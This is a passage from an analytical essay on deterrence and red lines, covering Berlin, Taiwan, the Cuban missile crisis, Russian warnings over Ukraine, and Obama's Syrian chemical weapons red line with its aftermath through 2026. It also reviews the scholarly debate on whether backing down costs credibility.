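A state or alliance can be vague about which act it forbids or about how it will respond. NATO's founding treaty is fairly clear on the first point and vague on the second. An armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all, but each then takes "such action as it deems necessary". Similarly, the garrison in West Berlin showed what territory the West would defend, but nobody had specified what would follow an attack.

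The Western commitment to the rest of Berlin was much looser, and East Germany's construction of the Wall in 1961 exposed the difference. The Western powers had claimed some rights in the whole city but could interpret them as not requiring them to knock down a wall. Schelling thought the Soviets probably expected them to choose that less dangerous reading. In *The Art of Commitment* he suggested that the Wall might not have gone up if the West had somehow committed itself to removing it by force. But that commitment might also have forced the West to fight over a wall, which is why governments leave themselves such loopholes. Even with the loophole, American officials had to argue afterwards that they had lost nothing they were entitled to, and some of their own supporters were disappointed.

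The main argument for being vague about the forbidden act is that an exact line seems to permit everything short of it. Many people think Acheson's defence perimeter speech of January 1950 invited the Korean War in this way, but Schelling doubted it. He knew of no decisive evidence that the speech had particularly influenced the Soviets, the Chinese or the Koreans, and Acheson had also said that American obligations to the United Nations would cover a country like South Korea. North Korea was already seeking Soviet support for an invasion before American troops left the South in 1949, and their departure may have mattered more than the speech.

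Eisenhower and Dulles tried to avoid giving this kind of permission over Quemoy. They announced that the United States might respond to an attack on the island, depending on whether it looked like part of an assault on Formosa. A firm promise to defend Quemoy would have obliged the United States to fight for it, and ruling out a defense would have offered it to the Communists. But the vague announcement left China to work out what sort of attack would look limited enough to be safe.

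American policy on Taiwan is clearer about the act than about the response. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States would regard any use of force to settle the island's future with "grave concern", but the law does not commit it to sending troops. Supporters of this policy fear that if Taiwan could count on American help whatever it did, it might declare independence and draw the United States into a war with China, a risk known as entrapment. A flat refusal to help might encourage China to invade. Critics worry that Beijing will take the vagueness as a sign that Washington wants a way out, which is probably how the Soviets read Western policy on East Berlin. A promise to defend Taiwan only if it did not declare independence would reduce the risk of entrapment, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as declaring independence.

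A state that stays vague about its response also avoids promising a punishment that would be foolish to carry out. On 22 October 1962, Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western hemisphere would require "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union," although his own defence policy called for responses in proportion to the provocation. Schelling found the threat impressive and not entirely incredible, but carrying it out after a single missile, perhaps one fired without orders from Moscow, might have been disastrous.

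### Eleven red lines in the Cuban missile crisis

Kennedy's threat was unusually specific for that crisis. Altman had used the Cuban crisis and the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949 as the two case studies for his theory. In later work, he used declassified records to trace eleven red lines from the Cuban crisis and look for where events departed from the usual theories. He found that governments often made a clear demand but stayed vague about the consequences of ignoring it.

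On 4 September 1962, for example, Kennedy named what the Soviets must not put in Cuba, including offensive ground-to-ground missiles, but warned only that otherwise "the gravest issues would arise." The Soviets knew enough to recognize that they were violating his demand, and because he had not specified a response, he was still free to choose a blockade over an air strike when they did.

Altman also cited data on threats of economic sanctions between 1971 and 2000. About 74 percent were specific about the demand, but only 47 percent were specific about the consequences. Threats with specific demands succeeded more often. This suggests that specificity helps, though governments may also find it easier to be specific when they ask for something small.

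Altman's other main argument was that a violation first opens a brief "window of credibility", in which the violator fears that punishment is coming. This differs from the common assumption that a declarer loses its credibility once it lets a violation go unpunished. A declarer that acts quickly can offer to hold back in exchange for concessions. Kennedy did this when he refrained from bombing the missile sites and the Soviets agreed to remove the missiles, although the blockade and his secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey also helped.

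Another red line in the same crisis was less successful. Kennedy's September statement had also warned against organised Soviet combat forces in Cuba, but about 41,000 Soviet troops turned out to be on the island. Most eventually left, but mainly because relations between Moscow and Fidel Castro had soured. All eleven red lines also come from one confrontation in which both governments feared nuclear war. That fear may have made them word their statements more carefully and trade concessions more willingly than they would in an ordinary dispute.

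### Russia's red lines over Ukraine

Russia has used salami tactics and has also had them used against it. *Salami Tactics* uses Russia's interventions in Georgia and Ukraine as a case study. Russia separated Abkhazia and South Ossetia from Georgia, and later Crimea from Ukraine, without provoking a major war with the West. After launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia set red lines of its own, warning Western governments about which weapons they could send.

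Many of these warnings concerned the type and range of weapons, so the West could increase its support in many small steps. In September 2022 Russia's foreign ministry said that supplying longer-range missiles would cross a red line and make the United States a party to the war. Western governments sent tanks and longer-range missiles in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. In September 2024 Vladimir Putin said that letting Ukraine fire Western missiles deep into Russia would mean that NATO countries were at war with Russia. President Biden allowed such strikes two months later. Russia loosened its nuclear doctrine and fired a new type of ballistic missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, but it did not attack a NATO country.

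Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, concluded in August 2024, after his troops had entered Russia's Kursk region, that the idea of Russian red lines had collapsed. He was largely right, if the test is whether Russia stopped the supply of weapons to Ukraine or punished the governments that sent them.

The other view is that the threats gave Russia time. Ukraine waited nearly a year for a promise of Western tanks and almost two and a half years for its first F-16s, while its allies debated whether each step would provoke Moscow. By the time the tanks were in action, Russian troops had built deep defences. Training and limited stocks account for some of the delay, so nobody can say exactly how much the threats added. It was also hard to isolate the effect of a threat in October 2025, when Putin warned that supplying American Tomahawk cruise missiles would bring a new stage of escalation.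 President Trump had been considering Ukraine's request for the missiles but held back after a phone call with Putin, and also said that the United States needed them itself.

The two views are compatible, since a threat can fail to prevent something and still delay it. Western governments were also far more cautious about sending combat units to fight the Russians, a step that was harder to take in small stages. Through 2025, none of them had openly done so. Schelling had noticed the same boundary in American support for Israel, where he thought a single company of American infantry would seem a greater act of participation than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

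## The Syrian chemical weapons red line, 2012 to 2013

Barack Obama drew his red line for Syria on 20 August 2012, near the end of a press briefing that was mostly about the American election. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had been fighting a rebellion for over a year. According to the White House transcript, the reporter Chuck Todd asked whether Obama envisaged using the American military in Syria, if only to keep the country's chemical weapons safe. Obama replied that he had not ordered any military engagement so far, but that the movement or use of "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons would cross a red line and "change my calculus."

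The threshold was vague. Obama did not say how many weapons counted as "a whole bunch." A government might also move chemical weapons to keep them away from rebels, which Washington would presumably have welcomed. He addressed the warning to "other players on the ground" as well as to Assad, but did not explain whom the United States would punish if a rebel group obtained the weapons.

The threatened response was vague too. Obama spoke of "enormous consequences", which could mean anything from sanctions to an invasion, and saying that his calculus would change did not commit him to act. But Todd had asked about military force, so it was natural to hear the answer as a threat to use it. Unlike Kennedy, whose warning of September 1962 left the consequences open but named the forbidden weapons, Obama left both open.

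Over the next eight months, the Obama administration narrowed what the red line prohibited. In September 2012 Leon Panetta, the defence secretary, said that Syria had moved some of its chemical weapons, apparently to secure them, and Washington did nothing about it. *Obama's Blurry Red Line* (Farley, 2013) quotes a White House letter of April 2013 to two senators, which defined the line as using chemical weapons or transferring them to terrorist groups. This definition left out other movement of the weapons and Obama's earlier threshold of a "whole bunch" of them. The same letter reported that American intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had already used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale, so Assad had probably crossed the line by the time the White House clarified it.

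### From small attacks to Ghouta

The best-known early attacks took place at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, in March 2013 and at Saraqib in April. In June the White House announced with high confidence that Assad's forces had used sarin several times. It estimated that the attacks had killed 100 to 150 people and promised the rebels more military support, which reportedly included small arms. If Assad was testing the red line, he had learned that small attacks would lead the United States to arm the rebels but not to launch air strikes.

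In the early hours of 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin landed on Ghouta, a belt of rebel-held suburbs around Damascus. United Nations inspectors had arrived in the capital three days earlier to investigate earlier alleged chemical attacks. The American government counted 1,429 dead, including at least 426 children, but did not explain in detail how it reached that figure. Britain's intelligence committee said at least 350 had died, and French analysts working from videos could confirm 281 deaths. Even the lowest figure was far higher than any reported from the previous attacks. Syria and Russia blamed the rebels.

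The United States, Britain and France prepared to strike. On 29 August the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle, and promised a second vote before British forces took part. He lost by 285 votes to 272. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to attack Syria but would ask Congress for authorisation first.

He explained this choice at a summit in St Petersburg on 6 September, recorded in the White House's *Remarks by President Obama in a Press Conference at the G20*. He said he could not honestly claim that the attack posed an imminent, direct threat to the United States, and his commanders had told him that a strike would work as well in a month as it would that day. He had expected "a heavy lift" in Congress, because Americans had been through more than a decade of war. Voters are supposed to impose audience costs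 on a president who makes an empty threat, but in a Pew poll taken around the time of his announcement, 48 percent opposed carrying out this one with air strikes and 29 percent were in favour.

In Stockholm two days earlier, a reporter had asked Obama whether he needed to strike to preserve his credibility. "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line," Obama answered. He pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments representing 98 percent of the world's population had joined, and to a 2003 American law, the Syria Accountability Act. Farley objected that the convention refers grave cases to the United Nations and the American law provides only for economic sanctions, so the threat of force was Obama's own. By attributing the line to others, Obama reduced what he personally stood to lose by not enforcing it, whereas Schelling advised governments to increase what they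 would lose by abandoning a commitment.

### The disarmament deal

On 9 September a reporter in London asked John Kerry, the secretary of state, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but added that Assad was not about to do it. Within hours Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, took up the idea and Syria welcomed it. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and neither chamber held one.

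The United States and Russia agreed in Geneva on 14 September that Syria would list its chemical weapons within a week and give them all up by mid-2014. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day, and on 27 September the Security Council made the plan binding. The council also warned of sanctions or force if Syria did not comply, but either would require a further resolution, which Russia could veto.

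Obama had told Assad not to use his chemical weapons, but the deal required Assad to surrender them. The deterrent threat had become a compellent one, as it did over Cuba. The deal could also remove the stockpile, whereas a limited strike would have left most of it in place, since bombing the stores might have spread the poison.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and the last of this declared stock left the country in June 2014. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that all the chemicals removed that year have been destroyed, along with the 27 production facilities that Syria declared. Assad lost most or all of the arsenal he admitted to having, probably a heavier loss than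 Obama's planned strike would have inflicted. The common claim that he crossed the red line without consequence is therefore wrong about 2013.

But Assad did not stop using chemical weapons. From April 2014 his forces dropped chlorine. Syria could keep chlorine because it has so many civilian uses, but the convention bans its use as a weapon. In *Nowhere to Hide* (2019), Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks during the war. They attributed about 98 percent to the government and dated about 90 percent to the period after Ghouta. Most involved chlorine and killed far fewer people than sarin had at Ghouta, so the count exaggerates how much worse things became, but it shows that the deal failed to restore the original red line against using chemical weapons.

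Assad had also kept some sarin or the means to make it. In April 2017 his air force used it on the town of Khan Shaykhun and killed more than 80 people. President Trump responded three days later by firing 59 cruise missiles at the air base the aircraft had come from. A year later, a chlorine attack on Douma killed 43 people, and the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites linked to the chemical weapons programme.

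### What inspectors have found since 2024

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors visit sites that his officials had never declared. In its May 2026 report, the OPCW listed 26 declared locations and more than 100 others that may have played a part in the programme. It had settled only 7 of the 26 questions it had raised since 2014 about Syria's declaration. Samples from corroding, buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents.

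That same month a team searching sites near the coast and in central Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) put the number at more than 70 and said ingredients for sarin were also found. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. The bombs matched those that Assad's air force dropped on Khan Shaykhun and Ltamenah in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*.

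Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, thinks the inspectors have confirmed that the 2013 declaration was a deliberate fraud. In their own report, the inspectors said only that the declaration could not be considered accurate and complete. At the Security Council in June, Russia's delegate warned against assigning blame before a proper investigation. It is hard to see how a government could forget a type of bomb that it was still dropping in 2017, though some gaps in a wartime inventory could be innocent.

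In June, Syria declared the finds, which included another production facility and a chemical used to make nerve agents. In August, it destroyed 42 of the bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed there under inspectors' supervision since 2014. These were "category three" weapons, which Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) describes as unfilled munitions and other equipment for releasing chemicals. The bombs show that Assad kept the means to deliver sarin, but they do not show how much sarin he kept.

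The search continues. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that inspectors identified more suspected production or delivery equipment in early November. Syria then announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, according to *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). The full size of the hidden stock may never be known. In *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubted that the country's declaration would ever be completely accurate, partly because of Israeli air strikes. After Assad fell, Israel bombed suspected chemical weapons sites to keep their contents from extremists.

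### Where the policy went wrong

Many critics think Obama should have enforced the line. French aircraft were ready to take off on 31 August when he called President François Hollande to say he would wait for Congress. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control analyst, and Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reported in *The Thick Red Line* (2017) that French officials felt Washington had abandoned them just before a joint operation and thought the damage to deterrence reached well beyond Syria.

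The strikes of 2017 and 2018 come closest to testing whether enforcement would have worked. Trump's first strike was prompt, but Assad's forces kept using chlorine. After the larger strike in 2018, there was little further use of chemical weapons, apart from a suspected chlorine attack in May 2019. The heavier punishment may have deterred Assad, but by mid-2018 his forces had also retaken most of the rebel areas around Damascus, so they had less reason to use gas there. A strike in 2013 might also have ended the chance of a disarmament deal and left Assad with all 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents.

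Another view is that Obama should never have drawn the line. Assad could read a threat against chemical weapons as permission to keep using artillery and bombs. By July 2013 the United Nations estimated that the war had killed more than 100,000 people, and gas had killed very few of them. The line also committed Obama to a fight he did not want. In *The Obama Doctrine* (2016), the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg reported that Obama was proud of having stepped back and thought proving one's willingness to bomb was among the worst reasons for bombing anyone. This is a reasonable defence of his decision in 2013, but it counts against his statement in 2012, which staked credibility he was unwilling to fight for.

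The deal complicates this view. Without the red line, the United States might not have threatened to strike after Ghouta, and without that threat Assad probably would not have given up anything. Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* describes him as agreeing under American and Russian pressure, to avoid air strikes.

In *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020), Wyn Bowen, Jeffrey Knopf and Matthew Moran criticised both sides of this debate for relying on what they called the "resolve plus bombs" formula, the belief that a threat succeeds if the declarer looks determined and has enough firepower. The formula fits the events of 2013 badly. Deterrence failed in August, when Obama had visibly backed down only over the smaller attacks that spring. Compellence, which is supposed to be harder, got results in September, after Parliament had voted no and while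 Congress looked likely to do the same and Kerry was promising an "unbelievably small" strike.

Part of the explanation is what Assad had at stake. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of punishment was enough to deter a target that would lose four times what it stood to gain. Suppose Assad thought that gas might save Damascus, and that he would lose only half as much from a limited strike as he stood to gain. By Schelling's formula, the chance of punishment would then have to exceed 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67 percent, to deter him, so a ruler who fears for his survival can find a threat fairly believable and still ignore it.

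Bowen, Knopf and Moran also emphasised the role of Russia, which wanted to prevent an American attack on its ally and had the influence in Damascus to arrange a concession. The deal also left Assad in power, so he could comply without risking what he cared about most. Altman's "window of credibility" helps explain the timing, because Assad and his Russian allies had the most reason to fear a strike in the weeks just after Ghouta.

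This account explains more than the other two, though it relies on guesses about how Assad weighed his choices. The discoveries of 2026 also make the September success look smaller than it did when Bowen and his colleagues wrote. Assad may have agreed so readily partly because he intended to keep some of what he promised to give up.

### Did backing down cost credibility elsewhere?

Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine about six months after the deal. Senator John McCain blamed Obama's "feckless" foreign policy, and French leaders also drew a connection. Both relied on Schelling's idea that commitments depend on one another. Political scientists have studied this idea for decades without agreeing on it.

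Daryl Press argued against the view that backing down destroys credibility in *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He thinks leaders in a crisis judge a threat by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to, and pay little attention to how the other side acted in the past. He studied records of German discussions about Britain and France before the Second World War, and of American and British discussions about the Soviet Union during the crises over Berlin and Cuba. From 1958 Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines for the West to leave Berlin and let them pass. If backing down destroyed credibility, Western officials should have come to dismiss his threats, but Press found that they took them more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

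These were all confrontations between great powers in which a mistake could have been catastrophic, so the leaders had strong reason to study the military balance closely. Leaders may rely more on past behaviour when less is at stake or when they have less information. Past behaviour can also shape a leader's view of what the other side cares about, and would then appear in the records as a judgement about interests.

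Jonathan Mercer reached a similar conclusion from psychology in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996). He argued that people attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances. Observers therefore explain an adversary's retreat by the situation and do not expect it to happen again, but they see an ally's retreat as weakness. Mercer tested this on three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia. His theory predicts that in 2013 Moscow would attribute Obama's hesitation to Congress while Paris would attribute it to Obama, and the French complaint fits this fairly well. But he tested the theory on only three crises among the same few European governments, and deciding whether a diplomat was blaming character or circumstances takes a good deal of interpretation.

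Frank Harvey and John Mitton disagreed with both in *Fighting for Credibility* (2016). They studied confrontations in Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Syria, in which the United States threatened a much weaker opponent that was unsure whether Washington would act. Opponents in this position, they argued, do study past American behavior. They think Assad and Putin took the threat of September 2013 seriously partly because Washington had so often used force since 1991. Harvey and Mitton had to infer this from public statements and the timing of the concession, and American military power might explain the concession just as well. Their conclusion is also awkward for critics of Obama, because it credits the Syrian deal partly to American credibility.

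The strongest evidence that backing down hurts a country comes from Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), a statistical study of military disputes between states. They found that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges afterwards. They also pointed out that research limited to crises misses the main effect a reputation for firmness would have, which is to discourage challenges before they begin. Press could therefore be right about how leaders reason during a crisis, even if reputation affects how often crises occur.

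Their result is an average, so it cannot show why any particular government acted. Countries that back down may also be weak or distracted in ways the data do not capture, which would invite further challenges regardless of what others thought of their resolve. Syria is also a doubtful example of backing down, since Obama withdrew his threat in return for a large concession.

The link between Syria and Russia's seizure of Crimea is weaker than the general finding. The United States had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine and had drawn no red line around Crimea. Obama warned of "costs" for military intervention on 28 February 2014, after Russian troops had seized the regional parliament. Ukraine's pro-Russian president had fled Kyiv less than a week earlier, and Russia had a major naval base on the peninsula. Putin hardly needed the example of Syria to conclude that Americans would not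 fight him there. Obama pointed out that Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, when George W. Bush was president and more than 100,000 American troops were in Iraq. Syria may still have made Putin more confident that the West would respond mildly, but historians would need Russian records of his decision to establish that.
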